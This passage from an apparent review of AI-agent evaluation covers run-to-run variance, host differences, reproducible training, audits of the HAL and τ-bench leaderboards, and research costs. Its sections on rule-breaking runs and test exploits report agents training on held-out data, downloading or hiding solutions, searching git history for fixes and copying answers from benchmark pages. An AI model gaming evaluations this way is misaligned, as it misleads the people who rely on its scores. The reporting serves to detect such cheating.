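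Rosenthal (2026) encountered the opposite fault in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, which used an agent to adjust the settings of a simulated distillation column (equipment that separates chemicals). Rosenthal tried to switch off the model's reasoning for its first answer in each cycle, but the host's software did not apply the setting and the model reasoned anyway.

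Tool calls are especially vulnerable because a model learns one format for them in training. The host uses a chat template to convert the conversation and tool definitions into that format, and a small mismatch can break the calls. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, from the open-source serving software project vLLM, recommends updated chat templates to make Kimi K2's tool calls work well on vLLM's engine. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, now publishes a tool for checking whether a host runs its models accurately. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which introduced the tool, describes releasing the weights as only half the battle.

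Hosts can also differ in ways that an accuracy test misses. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, compared providers in late 2025 and found differences in context length, speed, supported request formats and error messages. They did not measure the quality of answers. Their employer runs a service that measures and routes requests between hosts, so it benefits if customers think the choice of host matters. But context length is important for agents, because a run that needs 200,000 tokens of history will fail or lose information on a host that accepts only 128,000.

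A paper that uses an open-weight model therefore needs to report more than the model's name. Rosenthal's list of what to hold constant is a sensible minimum: the weights, the chat template, the sampling settings, the random seeds, the request protocol and the host. Papers should also give the date, since hosts update their software. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* records the hardware, software versions and launch settings for its own reference copies, so another team with enough GPUs could set up nearly identical ones.

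### 584 runs at one job

A pass rate over hundreds of tasks does not measure how much results might vary when an agent repeats one job. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, studied this by giving agents the same job hundreds of times. Each agent received a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, using eight facts such as the airline, the route and the departure time. The agent could run up to 40 experiments to improve the program's training code.

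The program had to learn from 100,000 flights from 2005. The agent could check its progress on another 100,000 from 2006, for which it also had the answers. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka then scored the finished program on a million other flights from 2006 that no agent had seen.

The score is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the program gives a randomly chosen late flight a higher risk than a randomly chosen punctual one. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ranking yields 1. The agents started with a program that had an AUC of 0.7148, so it correctly ordered about 71 of every 100 pairs of late and punctual flights.

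The experiment compared six harnesses (the paper calls them agents): Claude Code, Codex CLI, pi, OpenCode, OpenClaw and Hermes. A broad first study paired each harness with six hosted open-weight models, usually with three runs per pairing, for 116 runs. A deeper second study paired three of the harnesses with two models, with 52 runs per pairing, for 312 runs. A third study ran the same three harnesses 52 times each with GLM-5.3, a larger model, for 156 runs. This made 584 runs in total.

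These are the results of the 52-run pairings, leaving out runs that broke the task's rules:

| Harness and model | Runs counted | Mean AUC | Standard deviation | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pi, GLM-5.3 Flash | 52 | 0.7361 | 0.0104 | 0.7597 |
| Hermes, GLM-5.3 Flash | 47 | 0.7379 | 0.0112 | 0.7590 |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.3 Flash | 51 | 0.7400 | 0.0097 | 0.7596 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 52 | 0.7403 | 0.0096 | 0.7578 |
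| Hermes, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 49 | 0.7441 | 0.0109 | 0.7663 |
| pi, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 51 | 0.7456 | 0.0125 | 0.7695 |

The median standard deviation between runs of the same pairing was 0.0107, which is larger than the 0.0095 gap between the highest and lowest means. That gap is probably still real, because with about 50 runs per pairing, the standard error of a difference between two means is only about 0.002. But a team that compared the averages of three runs each of two pairings on the same model would have picked the worse pairing 28% to 44% of the time.

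Scoring errors explain almost none of this variation. The million test flights are enough to measure an AUC to within about 0.0005, and retraining a finished program changed its score by about 0.0002. The variation arose while the agents were working. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka couldn't tell how much of it came from sampling and how much from changes at the hosts, which did not disclose which build of a model they were serving.

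Moving from GLM-5.3 Flash to the larger GLM-5.3 raised the average AUC by 0.0091, more than seven standard errors. Even so, if each model had been run only once, the smaller one would have scored higher 28% of the time. The harness affected the price of a run, by more than twentyfold in one comparison. It also affected how much the larger model improved AUC, with gains of 0.0152 with pi, 0.0067 with Hermes and 0.0055 with OpenCode.

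Ten of the 312 runs in the deeper study broke the rules, including the seven with the highest scores. Five of the ten had trained their program on the 2006 flights that were meant only for checking progress. The other five computed features from the whole batch of flights they were supposed to predict one at a time. Removing the ten lowers the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but hardly changes the differences between pairings.

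None of these runs had access to the final test flights. The programs that trained on extra data from 2006 may have been better at predicting that year's flights, which would make their scores accurate but unfairly obtained. If about 3% of runs break the rules, a study of three runs would include no violations about 90% of the time, so small studies would usually miss the behaviour. But if a team keeps only its highest-scoring run, that run is unusually likely to be a violation.

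Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka then tested the finished programs on a million flights from 2007. The rule-abiding programs kept only a third of their average improvement over the starting code, 0.0092 instead of 0.0280, and 33 of the 446 did worse than the starting code. The spread between the six pairings' means shrank from 0.0095 to 0.0021. Within pairings, programs' scores on the 2006 and 2007 flights were only weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.38. The paper does not establish why. More runs on the 2006 flights would have measured the improvement on that year's flights more precisely, without showing that most of it would disappear on the 2007 flights.

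All of this comes from one task with one dataset, so the size of the effects could be quite different elsewhere. The finding that single runs mislead is better supported, since Bjarnason and colleagues found the same with other models and 500 other tasks.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose two agents' true averages differ by *δ*, and each agent's scores have a standard deviation of *σ* between runs. After *n* runs of each, the difference between the two observed averages has a standard error of *σ*√(2/*n*). For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the observed difference has to exceed *z*₁ = 1.96 standard errors. To pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another *z*₂ = 0.84 standard errors above it. So we need *δ* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)*σ*√(2/*n*), which gives

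*n* = 2(*z*₁ + *z*₂)²*σ*²/*δ*²

With the flight task's *σ* of 0.0107 and a difference of 0.005, the formula gives 2 × 7.85 × 4.58, or about 72 runs of each agent. Detecting half that difference takes four times as many runs, about 288 each, because *δ* is squared. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka round the formula to 16*σ*²/*δ*². For the widest differences they observed between harnesses on the same model, it gives 39 to 113 runs of each harness.

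On SWE-bench Verified, the median standard deviation was 1.5 percentage points. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement there takes about 9 rounds per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36, which is 18,000 runs per agent on the benchmark's 500 tasks. With one round per agent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.1 points, so a 2-point gain is weak evidence of improvement.

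Researchers should set *δ* before they see any results, as the smallest difference that would change a decision. The differences in the flight study were chosen afterwards because they were the largest, which makes them look easier to detect than they are. The formula also covers only variation between runs on the same tasks, so it can't predict whether the better agent in 2006 will still be better in 2007.

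Comparing agents reliably takes dozens of runs, but three can be enough to get a better program. Picking the best rule-abiding program out of three attempts raised the median AUC by 0.0081, almost as much as using the larger model did.

### Training the model again

Training usually starts from random weights and goes through the data in a shuffled order, so each trained model is one of many that the same process could have produced. This doesn't cause differences between studies of a released model, because everyone downloads the same weights. It matters when a paper claims that a certain dataset or method produces better agents. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite a 2020 experiment that fine-tuned one model 2,100 times, changing only the random seed, and got substantially different results.

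Fixing the seed is not enough to reproduce a model's weights. Each training step adds up corrections from many examples across many GPUs. Rounding makes the sum differ slightly between runs, so the next step starts from slightly different weights, and the differences carry forward. Donaghy and colleagues list further causes. Some chips compute *a* × *b* + *c* in one operation and round once, while others multiply and add separately and round twice. Different makes of processor produce different random numbers from the same seed. The order of the data can also depend on how many GPUs share the work.

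Engineers can suppress much of this variation on a single type of machine. Hatta describes research that reproduced seven deep-learning models exactly by recording and replaying the random choices in training. According to the documentation of PyTorch, the most common training software, training can likewise be made repeatable on one platform, but results are not guaranteed to match between ordinary processors and GPUs. This limits outside checks, because people who want to verify a model rarely own the same kind of cluster as the company that trained it.

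Open-1B is an attempt to solve this. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn wrote software that performs every sum in a fixed order and always rounds the same way. It computes each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the numbers don't depend on the hardware. The training data form a single stream whose order stays the same however many GPUs read it.

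To audit a training step, an outsider starts from the published weights and data and reconstructs the exact examples used in that step. Their computer does the work of each GPU in the original cluster in turn, adds up the corrections in the original order, and updates the weights. It then compares a hash, a short fingerprint of the result, with the one Gensyn published. A single changed bit would give a different hash. The audit can run on an ordinary processor or a consumer graphics card.

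The model is small, but training it on 400 billion tokens still took about four weeks on 48 Nvidia H100 GPUs. One auditor could not realistically repeat that, since it would take more than three and a half years on a single H100. Donaghy and colleagues propose that many volunteers each check some of the 80,957 training steps. The volunteers would have to check nearly every step to rule out tampering. Donaghy and colleagues note that a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor, and if volunteers checked a random 1% of the steps, a single falsified step would go undetected 99% of the time.

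Making training exactly reproducible made it about five times slower than an optimised ordinary version, even though Gensyn had used 8-bit arithmetic to save time. Open-1B averages 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size. OLMo had ten times as much training data, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the method.

The audit also covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from general text. An agent needs further training to follow instructions and use tools, and Open-1B has had none. Donaghy and colleagues describe their library of reproducible operations as proprietary, even though the project is meant to replace trust with checking. Auditors can confirm that the seed and data produced these weights, but because the run used only one seed, they can't tell how the recipe would have turned out with another.

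### What the published weights change

Closed models limit reproducibility, as Yin and colleagues noted in 2023, but publishing the weights removes only some of the variation in results. A saved copy of the weights doesn't change, and nobody can retire it. Researchers who can afford the hardware can also run the model themselves instead of relying on a host, and with enough engineering they can eliminate rounding differences.

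The main benefit of open release for those who have to rent a hosted model is that they can measure what the host has done to it. Artificial Analysis can express a host's accuracy as a percentage of the reference only because it can run the reference itself, which no outsider could do for Claude or GPT. Similarly, a published training recipe lets other teams measure how much a result depends on the random seed, if they can pay for several training runs.

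Open agents' results still vary from run to run because of sampling, but measuring this variation doesn't require the weights. A team can also run a closed agent 72 times, provided it finishes before the company changes the model. Fifty runs of a dated version of a closed model, with saved traces, can therefore be better evidence than one run of an open-weight model on an unnamed host.

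## Checking published scores from agents' logs

A company can keep its model secret while the people who test it publish the traces, the grading code and the cost of each call. Outsiders can then recompute the agent's score from these records.

In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) used agents' logs to check the published scores on two carefully maintained leaderboards, HAL and τ²-bench. Without running any agents or calling any models, Liu found errors large enough to change rankings.

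### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is run by a team at Princeton University. According to *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), they built it because researchers kept writing their own test software, which was slow and full of bugs, and rarely reported what their agents cost. The team calls its shared software an evaluation harness, but "test program" is less confusing because the software sits outside another harness, which drives the model.

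A developer enters an agent by supplying a function that takes a task and returns an answer. The test program starts the agent, often on its own virtual machine, and gives it the task. A logging library called Weave records every call to the model. The test program then adds up the tokens, converts them to dollars and runs the benchmark's grader.

Kapoor and colleagues collected 21,730 runs this way, using nine models (seven of them closed) on nine benchmarks in programming, web navigation, science and customer service. They released all the logs, which contain about 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* site now lists 26,597 runs, though the team has stopped adding new models.

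Kapoor and colleagues had language models search the logs for suspicious behaviour and found that one of HAL's own entries, for an airline benchmark, used a harness containing examples from the test itself. They removed the harness's results from the leaderboard in December 2025.

### An agent graded half the time

That benchmark, TAU-bench Airline, has 50 tasks in which an agent changes flight reservations for a simulated customer. The grader compares the final state of the airline's database with the state that a reference solution produces. HAL ran nine models in two harnesses: Tool-Calling, written for this benchmark, and the Generalist, which HAL also uses elsewhere. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, the Generalist scored 13 percentage points lower than Tool-Calling. A reader could easily conclude that a general-purpose harness lowers accuracy.

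Liu traced the gap to the way runs end. TAU-bench grades a run only if the agent transfers the customer to a human or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist usually sends a closing message and exits. If the agent hasn't already transferred the customer, the simulated customer usually sends no stop signal, so TAU-bench never grades the run and HAL records it as a failure. TAU-bench graded 98% of Tool-Calling's runs but only 51% of the Generalist's.

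Liu then graded the missing runs by applying the agent's logged tool calls, in order, to a fresh copy of the database and comparing the result with the reference. This raised the Generalist's overall accuracy from 30% to 43% and closed the gap.

| Model | Tool-Calling | Generalist, as published | Generalist, all runs graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 52% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 37% | 50% |
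| o3 | 49% | 20% | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 34% | 43% |
| o4-mini | 41% | 18% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 38% | 17% | 37% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 31% | 10% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29% | 20% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 20% | 32% |

The Generalist still trails for seven of the nine models, mostly by one to three points. The overall tie depends on its leads with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each of its percentages comes from only 40 to 82 runs, so the small differences could be due to chance.

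Liu also tested the method on runs that HAL had graded. It reproduced the recorded result for 97% of Tool-Calling's runs and 84% of the Generalist's. Nearly all the Generalist's mismatches were runs that HAL had passed and Liu's method failed, so the corrected score of 43% is more likely too low than too high.

The grading rule, which Liu applied correctly, is a bigger worry. On tasks that only require looking something up, TAU-bench passes any run that leaves the database unchanged, even if the agent did nothing useful. Most of the Generalist's gain came from these tasks. On tasks that require a change to the database, its accuracy rose only from 28% to 33%, although the 23 additional passes do contain the required change. HAL's page *τ-bench (airline, original)* warns that 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults in their grading or wording.

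Kapoor and colleagues found that the specialised harness beat the general one in 9 of 12 comparisons on a benchmark of reproducing research papers, and in 11 of 12 on a benchmark of software repairs. Liu's finding doesn't affect those results, so the correction doesn't show that general harnesses are as good as specialised ones everywhere.

### Double costs and borrowed actions

HAL also listed many runs at twice their real cost. When an agent calls a model through a wrapper library, Weave can log the wrapper's call and the call inside it as separate entries with the same response and token count. HAL added up all the entries. Of the 134 runs Liu checked, HAL reported exactly double the real usage for 70 and the correct usage for 46.

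The leaderboard page *TAU-bench Airline*, for example, listed Claude Opus 4.1 with high reasoning effort at $149.98. Liu showed that counting each call once gives $74.99. Either is a believable price for 50 tasks. The error depended on the harness and the model's provider, so it distorted comparisons between agents, which would not have happened if HAL had doubled every figure. The distortion matters a lot when comparing two harnesses running the same model, though little when comparing models whose prices differ tenfold.

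HAL's TAU-bench traces also recorded the reference solution's actions as the agent's. TAU-bench keeps a list of every action that changes or queries its database. To work out the correct final state, the grader resets the database and runs the reference solution in the same environment, which adds the solution's actions to the agent's list. HAL saved the whole list after this step.

Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of those records, the agent had made no tool calls, yet the record contained the complete reference solution. A researcher who counted the actions in these records, or trained a model on them, would mix the grader's actions with the agent's.

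Liu could separate the two because HAL's raw logs also contained the model's own output. Liu first looked for the grader's actions only at the end of each record, which missed 73 Generalist runs where they appeared in the middle, and later posted a correction. Liu had published the scripts, so other people could check the audit just as Liu had checked HAL.

### New graders for old traces

Benchmarks change after release, and rescoring saved traces takes little compute and keeps old results comparable. But a new grader can misread an old file. Liu tested this on τ²-bench, the successor to TAU-bench.

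One update to the benchmark's banking tasks fixed the grader, and the developers announced that scores would change. Gemini 3 Flash moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Another update changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks, with no warning that scores would no longer be comparable. When Liu rescored four older files, 77 of 800 results changed, some to passes and some to failures.

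The rescoring program gave wrong scores for four files from the telecom tasks. In these tasks the customer's side has its own tools, which the agent also operates in "solo" mode. The program recognises solo runs by the agent's name, but the four files used a slightly different name. It therefore rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools, and every replayed call to those tools failed. The program printed warnings but still returned scores. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 percentage points, with the largest drop from 99% to 17%.

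Only the telecom case is clearly a malfunction, and it affects people who rescore those files, not the scores first recorded in them. The banking update was a legitimate correction, and it reversed 4 of the 136 pairwise orderings among 17 entries. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) describes a similar correction to Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Fixing 28 of its 89 tasks raised agents' scores by up to 12 points, but the old and new rankings of 19 agents had a correlation of 0.958. So a new grader can make scores from different versions incomparable while leaving most of the ranking unchanged.

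### What HAL's maintainers did

Liu reported the three HAL errors on September 3, 2026. On October 7 the maintainers replied that they had reproduced all three, and they had already added notices to the leaderboard. The notices explain that some costs are overstated, that the Generalist's airline scores are a lower bound, and that users of the traces should remove the grader's actions.

By November 3 the maintainers had not recalculated the costs or changed the downloadable traces. Anyone who had downloaded the traces earlier would not see the notices. The developers of TAU-bench and τ²-bench had not replied to Liu's reports, and an outside contributor's fix for the telecom problem was still waiting for approval.

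Liu proposes that leaderboards publish a few extra figures. If HAL had listed the Generalist as "30% accurate, 51% graded", readers would have been suspicious. Total logged usage exactly twice the usage from outermost calls would point to double counting. Traces should also record whether each action came from the agent, the simulated customer or the grader, and each score should be listed with the version of the grader that produced it.

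These checks require someone to examine the logs. HAL's traces and code were public, but rerunning the published calculation would have produced the same wrong numbers. Liu found the mistakes by recalculating the numbers from the individual model calls.

### What a closed agent's traces can establish

Outsiders can use a closed agent's saved work to answer new questions as well as to recompute a score. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, asked software maintainers to review code that Claude models and GPT-5 had written in Epoch AI's earlier tests. The maintainers found that much of the code that had passed the automatic tests was not good enough to accept.

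But traces can't replace repeated runs. *TAU-bench Airline* lists one run per entry, so its traces can't show how much an entry's score varies between runs. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on open-weight Qwen models four scientific tasks, with five runs for each combination of settings. In 42% of combinations, some runs finished in time and others didn't. They released 18,240 traces, so readers can measure this variation from the repeated runs.

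Traces are also weak evidence about why an agent behaved as it did. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents that checked their answers were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. Checking may have helped, or answers to easy tasks may have been easier to check. Telling these explanations apart requires an experiment that varies how much the agent checks. In one such experiment, Wiedmann and colleagues found that asking the agent to verify its answer barely changed its behaviour, while giving it a dedicated verification tool changed it considerably. Researchers can run this kind of experiment on a closed agent only while it is still available, and even then they can't inspect the model's internal workings.

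### Finding agents that exploit the test

Agents' logs are most useful when a score is accurate but the agent didn't earn it. NIST, the US standards agency, describes how users of SWE-bench Verified discovered agents searching a software project's git history, the stored record of changes to the code, for later versions that may already contain the fix. The SWE-bench team had published logs of leaderboard entries, so outsiders could assess how much the loophole had affected earlier results, which they couldn't have done from the scores alone.

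Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* describes several exploits on its own leaderboard. An agent called ForgeCode downloaded solutions from the internet and put them in the instructions it wrote for itself, and the Terminal-Bench team changed the scores of those runs to zero. The team now requires traces for every passing run, and a language model will inspect them for such exploits. Traces may not reveal every exploit, however. The developers of another agent, OB-1, had hidden encrypted solutions inside the program, and an outsider might discover these only by examining the program itself.

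Reading only a few logs can easily miss cheating. In its own tests, NIST found that cheating produced a successful result in at least 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. At that rate, someone who read 100 randomly chosen logs would have about a 74% chance of seeing no such case. NIST uses several language models to flag suspicious logs, then has people review them.

The logs can also show that evaluators ran the same test differently. NIST realised from other evaluators' published traces that they had run SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while NIST had allowed it.

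### What publishing traces can give away

A trace of a successful run is often a worked solution to the task. If it goes online, a future model may learn it in training, or an agent may find it during a test. This already happens with the benchmarks themselves. Kirgis (2025), a member of the HAL team, shows Claude 3.7 Sonnet finding a benchmark's page in a web search and taking the answer from it. HAL therefore encrypts its traces, but it also publishes the decryption script. The encryption should keep out automated collectors, but not a person or capable agent looking for the answers.

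For tests whose answers must stay secret, NIST suggests publishing traces for a representative subset of tasks. If an evaluator can't publish any traces, perhaps because of commercial secrecy, it can still disclose the settings and explain how it checked for cheating. This lets readers judge the method but not recompute the score.

HAL's airline traces raise few privacy concerns because the customers are simulated. Traces from real work could contain source code, private messages or passwords, and removing these may also remove what a reader needs to understand the run. Letting a few outside researchers examine such traces under a confidentiality agreement would often be safer than publishing them.

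Evaluators also can't publish Codex's reasoning, because OpenAI encrypts it. Kapoor and colleagues note that OpenAI doesn't disclose how many tokens its models may use at each reasoning setting either. If an evaluator publishes every tool call such an agent made, outsiders can recompute its score, but they can't read the reasoning between the calls.

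## What closed and open agents cost to study

Yin and colleagues argued in 2023 that closed models made agent research too expensive. Prices have changed a lot since then. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens in 2025, and Opus 5.5 now costs $4. But token price is only part of a study's cost, and another part often differs more between agents.

### The bill for one study

For *n* runs, the cost is roughly

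*C* = *n* × [*I* × ((1 − *h*)*p* + *hc*) + *Oq* + *t*] + *F*

*I* and *O* are the input and output tokens in a run, and *p* and *q* are their prices. A share *h* of the input is read from the prompt cache, which stores the endpoint's computation on text it has already processed, and is billed at the lower price *c*. Tool charges are *t*, and include web searches, which cost $10 per thousand at both Anthropic and OpenAI. *F* covers hardware, engineering time and storage.

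Input tokens far outnumber output tokens because an agent resends its history at every step. The 312 runs in the deeper flight-delay study used 1.86 billion input tokens and 25.1 million output tokens, a ratio that Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka put at about 74 to 1. If each of 100 steps adds 1,000 tokens to the history, the final history is 100,000 tokens long, but the agent has sent 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or 5.05 million tokens.

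At the rates in Anthropic's *Pricing*, that input would cost $20.20 with Opus 5.5 and no cache. With a cache that works perfectly, storing each new token once costs $5 per million tokens and rereading the rest costs $0.20 per million, for a total of $1.49. The discount applies only if the beginning of the prompt stays the same and the next request arrives before the stored copy expires, by default after five minutes. A slow test suite can therefore make the next step much more expensive, and so can a harness that rewrites its history to save tokens.

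Storage usually costs little. The logs and container files from the flight study take up 43 GB, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Engineering is a larger expense. Kapoor and colleagues report that before they built HAL, setting up a single benchmark could take one person a week, and that a bug in their logging library took months to resolve. These costs arise with both open and closed models.

### What HAL paid

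Kapoor and colleagues put the cost of HAL's 21,730 runs at about $40,000, or $1.84 each. HAL's records counted some model calls twice, so this total may be too high. Liu found that the recorded costs exceeded the real ones by 36.5% across 133 benchmark evaluations. If the whole $40,000 were inflated by the same proportion, the real cost would be about $29,300, or $1.35 a run.

The total probably comes from the affected records. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) added the recorded costs of 242 HAL evaluations to reach about $46,000, and attributed the difference from $40,000 to evaluations that the team ran later. But Liu's 133 evaluations did not include the web-browsing benchmarks, one of which is HAL's most expensive, so 36.5% may not be the right correction for the rest. HAL also charged one harness's cached tokens at full price. It seems safest to treat $40,000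 as an upper estimate of the model charges, excluding salaries.

Costs also vary widely around the average. On HAL's software-repair tasks, Ndzomga found recorded costs ranging from $0.08 per task with the open-weight DeepSeek R1 to $32 with Claude Opus 4.1 at high reasoning effort, with a median of $3.26. Detecting a 2-point difference between two agents on the full SWE-bench Verified takes about 9,000 runs, which would cost $720 at the lowest rate, about $29,000 at the median and $288,000 at the highest.

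Yin and colleagues had a point about the most expensive closed models. Kapoor and colleagues ran most of their evaluations only once because repeating them cost too much, and they skipped Opus 4.1 on one web benchmark after estimating that it would cost $20,000. They also had help that many groups lack, including several grants and free credits from OpenAI and Google for testing those companies' models. Money wasn't always enough, because Anthropic by default limited even its highest tier to $5,000 of usage a month, and larger evaluations needed special approval.

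Researchers can save money by running fewer tasks. Ndzomga proposes keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, since tasks that nearly every agent passes or fails reveal little about which agent is better. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and mostly preserved the rankings. It preserved the scores much less accurately, particularly for unfamiliar harnesses, so the method suits a leaderboard better than a study of how often an agent succeeds.

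### The same model at $0.08 and $1.86

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also compared what six harnesses would cost on the flight task with one open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, from one host. They had paid for flat-rate plans, so these figures are projections from the host's price list, averaged over two or three runs each:

| Harness | Share of input read from the cache | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
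| pi | 97–98% | $0.08 |
| OpenClaw | 97–98% | $0.09 |
| Codex CLI | 92–96% | $0.15 |
| OpenCode | 64–80% | $0.31 |
| Hermes | 56–89% | $0.60 |
| Claude Code | 2–11% | $1.86 |

At these rates, a study of 312 runs would cost about $25 with pi and $580 with Claude Code, though the model's licence is the same in both cases.

Most of the gap comes from the cache. If Claude Code had used the cache as much as pi did, its runs would have cost about $0.20. The rest of the gap comes from the extra tokens it used. Claude Code isn't always this expensive. With the newer DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the same host, it read 96% to 97% of its input from the cache. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka did not find out why the cache failed with the older model, but the failure was evidently specific to that combination of harness, host and model.

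A team might not notice such a failure, because the agent still works and companies report cached tokens differently. Some include them in the input total, and others list them separately. *Harness or Model?* (2026), a comparison of coding agents, had to correct its own records because its software had added cached tokens to totals that already included them. A run that read 900 of its 1,000 input tokens from the cache and wrote 50 to it appeared to have used 1,950 input tokens, so its cache share looked like 46% instead of 90%.

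### Closed and open prices

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared models by applying different price lists to the tokens from the 312 runs. The table below adds four closed models at the prices Anthropic and OpenAI listed in autumn 2026, using OpenAI's rates for shorter prompts. All amounts are rounded to the nearest $10.

| Model | Type | No cache | 90% of input from the cache |
|---|---|---|---|
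| GPT-6 Luna | Closed | $200 | $50 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash (the models used) | Open-weight | $240 | $50 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | $2,720 | $810 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Closed | $3,980 | $960 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | $4,030 | $1,010 |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | $5,270 | $1,340 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | $7,950 | $1,580 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | $19,880 | $4,790 |

The price of using a model depends much more on its size and quality than on whether its weights are public. Small models are cheap whether open or closed. Kimi K3, one of the strongest open-weight models, costs more to rent than GPT-6 Sol. The closed flagships are still the most expensive, so researchers who need to study the best agents will pay more.

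These prices are for a fixed number of tokens, but another model might need half or three times as many for the same job, and it might fail more often. When the aim is to get work done, a better measure is the cost per solved task, which is the cost of a run divided by the success rate. An agent that costs $0.50 a run and succeeds 25% of the time costs $2.00 per solved task, while one that costs $0.90 a run and succeeds 60% of the time costs $1.50.

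By this kind of measure, closed models have sometimes been better value. Kapoor and colleagues identified the models that gave the most accuracy for a given budget on each of HAL's nine benchmarks. The closed Gemini 2.0 Flash was among them on seven benchmarks and DeepSeek R1 on none, even though R1 could be very cheap per task. HAL's uneven double counting may have changed some of these results.

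*Harness or Model?* includes a more recent pair, the closed Gemini 3.5 Flash, which solved 44.9% of the coding tasks, and the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2, rented from a host, which solved 19.7%. DeepSeek would have to cost less than 44% as much per run as Gemini to be cheaper per solved task. The study has usage records for only 16 of DeepSeek's 131 attempts, too few to determine whether it was. Many of DeepSeek's attempts ended in errors, so its low score partly reflects how the system was running.

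Several attempts with a cheap model can also replace one attempt with an expensive model. Bragg and colleagues want benchmarks to report costs because even a simple majority vote over repeated answers can raise accuracy. In the flight study, one run of GLM-5.3 in OpenCode cost $9.13 at list prices without caching and reached an average AUC of 0.7455. Three runs of the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash cost about $1.74, and the best of the three typically scored 0.7486. With pi, however, a single run of the larger model did better than the best of three runs of the smaller one.

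### Running the weights yourself

The alternative to renting an open-weight model is to buy the hardware to run it. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) estimates that Kimi K2, the predecessor of K3, needs 16 Nvidia A100 processors with 80 GB of memory each, for a total of $240,000, or $15,000 per processor. Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes of weights would fill 35 of these processors, which would cost $525,000, about 13 times HAL's entire recorded bill.

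How much a laboratory saves by buying a machine depends on how much it uses the machine. If *H* is the price of the hardware, *V* the number of runs per day, *r* the cost of a rented run and *s* the cost of electricity and upkeep for a run on the laboratory's own machine, the purchase pays for itself after *H*/(*V*(*r* − *s*)) days.

If 90% of the input came from the cache, a run of the flight task on a rented Kimi K3 would cost about $4.30. Even if electricity and upkeep were free, a laboratory would need about 123,000 runs to recover $525,000, or 112 runs every day for three years. It would need about 104,000 runs compared with Opus 5.5, at about $5.10 a run, and about 171,000 compared with GPT-6 Sol, at about $3.10. The actual thresholds are probably higher because the calculation leaves out staff, networking and the memory that holds the agents' histories, though newer processors might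 lower them.

Few research groups have that much work, and hosting companies have an advantage because they can share each machine among many customers. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* gives the 16-processor machine a capacity of 507 million tokens a month. This assumes 800 tokens per second for eight hours a day on 22 working days, which is about a quarter of what the machine could produce running continuously.

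Small models can run on consumer hardware, which pays for itself sooner the more it is used. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) calculates that an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, would take 8,772 days to pay for itself at one million tokens a day and 292 days at 30 million. An agent can use 30 million tokens in only five runs of the flight task. But the shorter estimate assumes short prompts, and payback takes 5 to 30 times as long when prompts contain long documents. Agents' prompts are long too, so a laboratory should test its own workload before buying. A university that already owns suitable processors doesn't need to consider the purchase price.

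Comparing costs also makes sense only if the research question can be studied with either agent. A study that changes a model's weights or reads its internal activations can't use an ordinary closed endpoint at any price. Providers may even withdraw the limited fine-tuning they offer for closed models. OpenAI still lists training for o4-mini at $100 an hour, but it is closing the service and no longer accepts new users.

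### Who pays for openness

The developer of an open-weight model pays to train it, but other companies can then sell access to it without having to recover that expense, unless the licence requires a payment. This competition helps researchers who rent access, but it means someone else has to finance the training, whether a company with other income, a government or a charity. Training even the tiny Open-1B took weeks on a cluster of 48 processors.

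When a developer publishes a model's weights, whoever downloads them pays to run the model. A small model needs a graphics card, but Kimi K3 needs half a million dollars' worth of processors, so most university groups that work with it will rent it and have only black-box access.

Published traces are much cheaper to use. HAL's sponsors paid for the original runs, and Liu's audit needed no new ones. Ndzomga likewise used existing results to study how to shorten benchmarks. If the first team publishes its traces, later researchers can study a closed agent at almost no cost, provided the traces can answer their questions.

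## What auditors can test with each level of access

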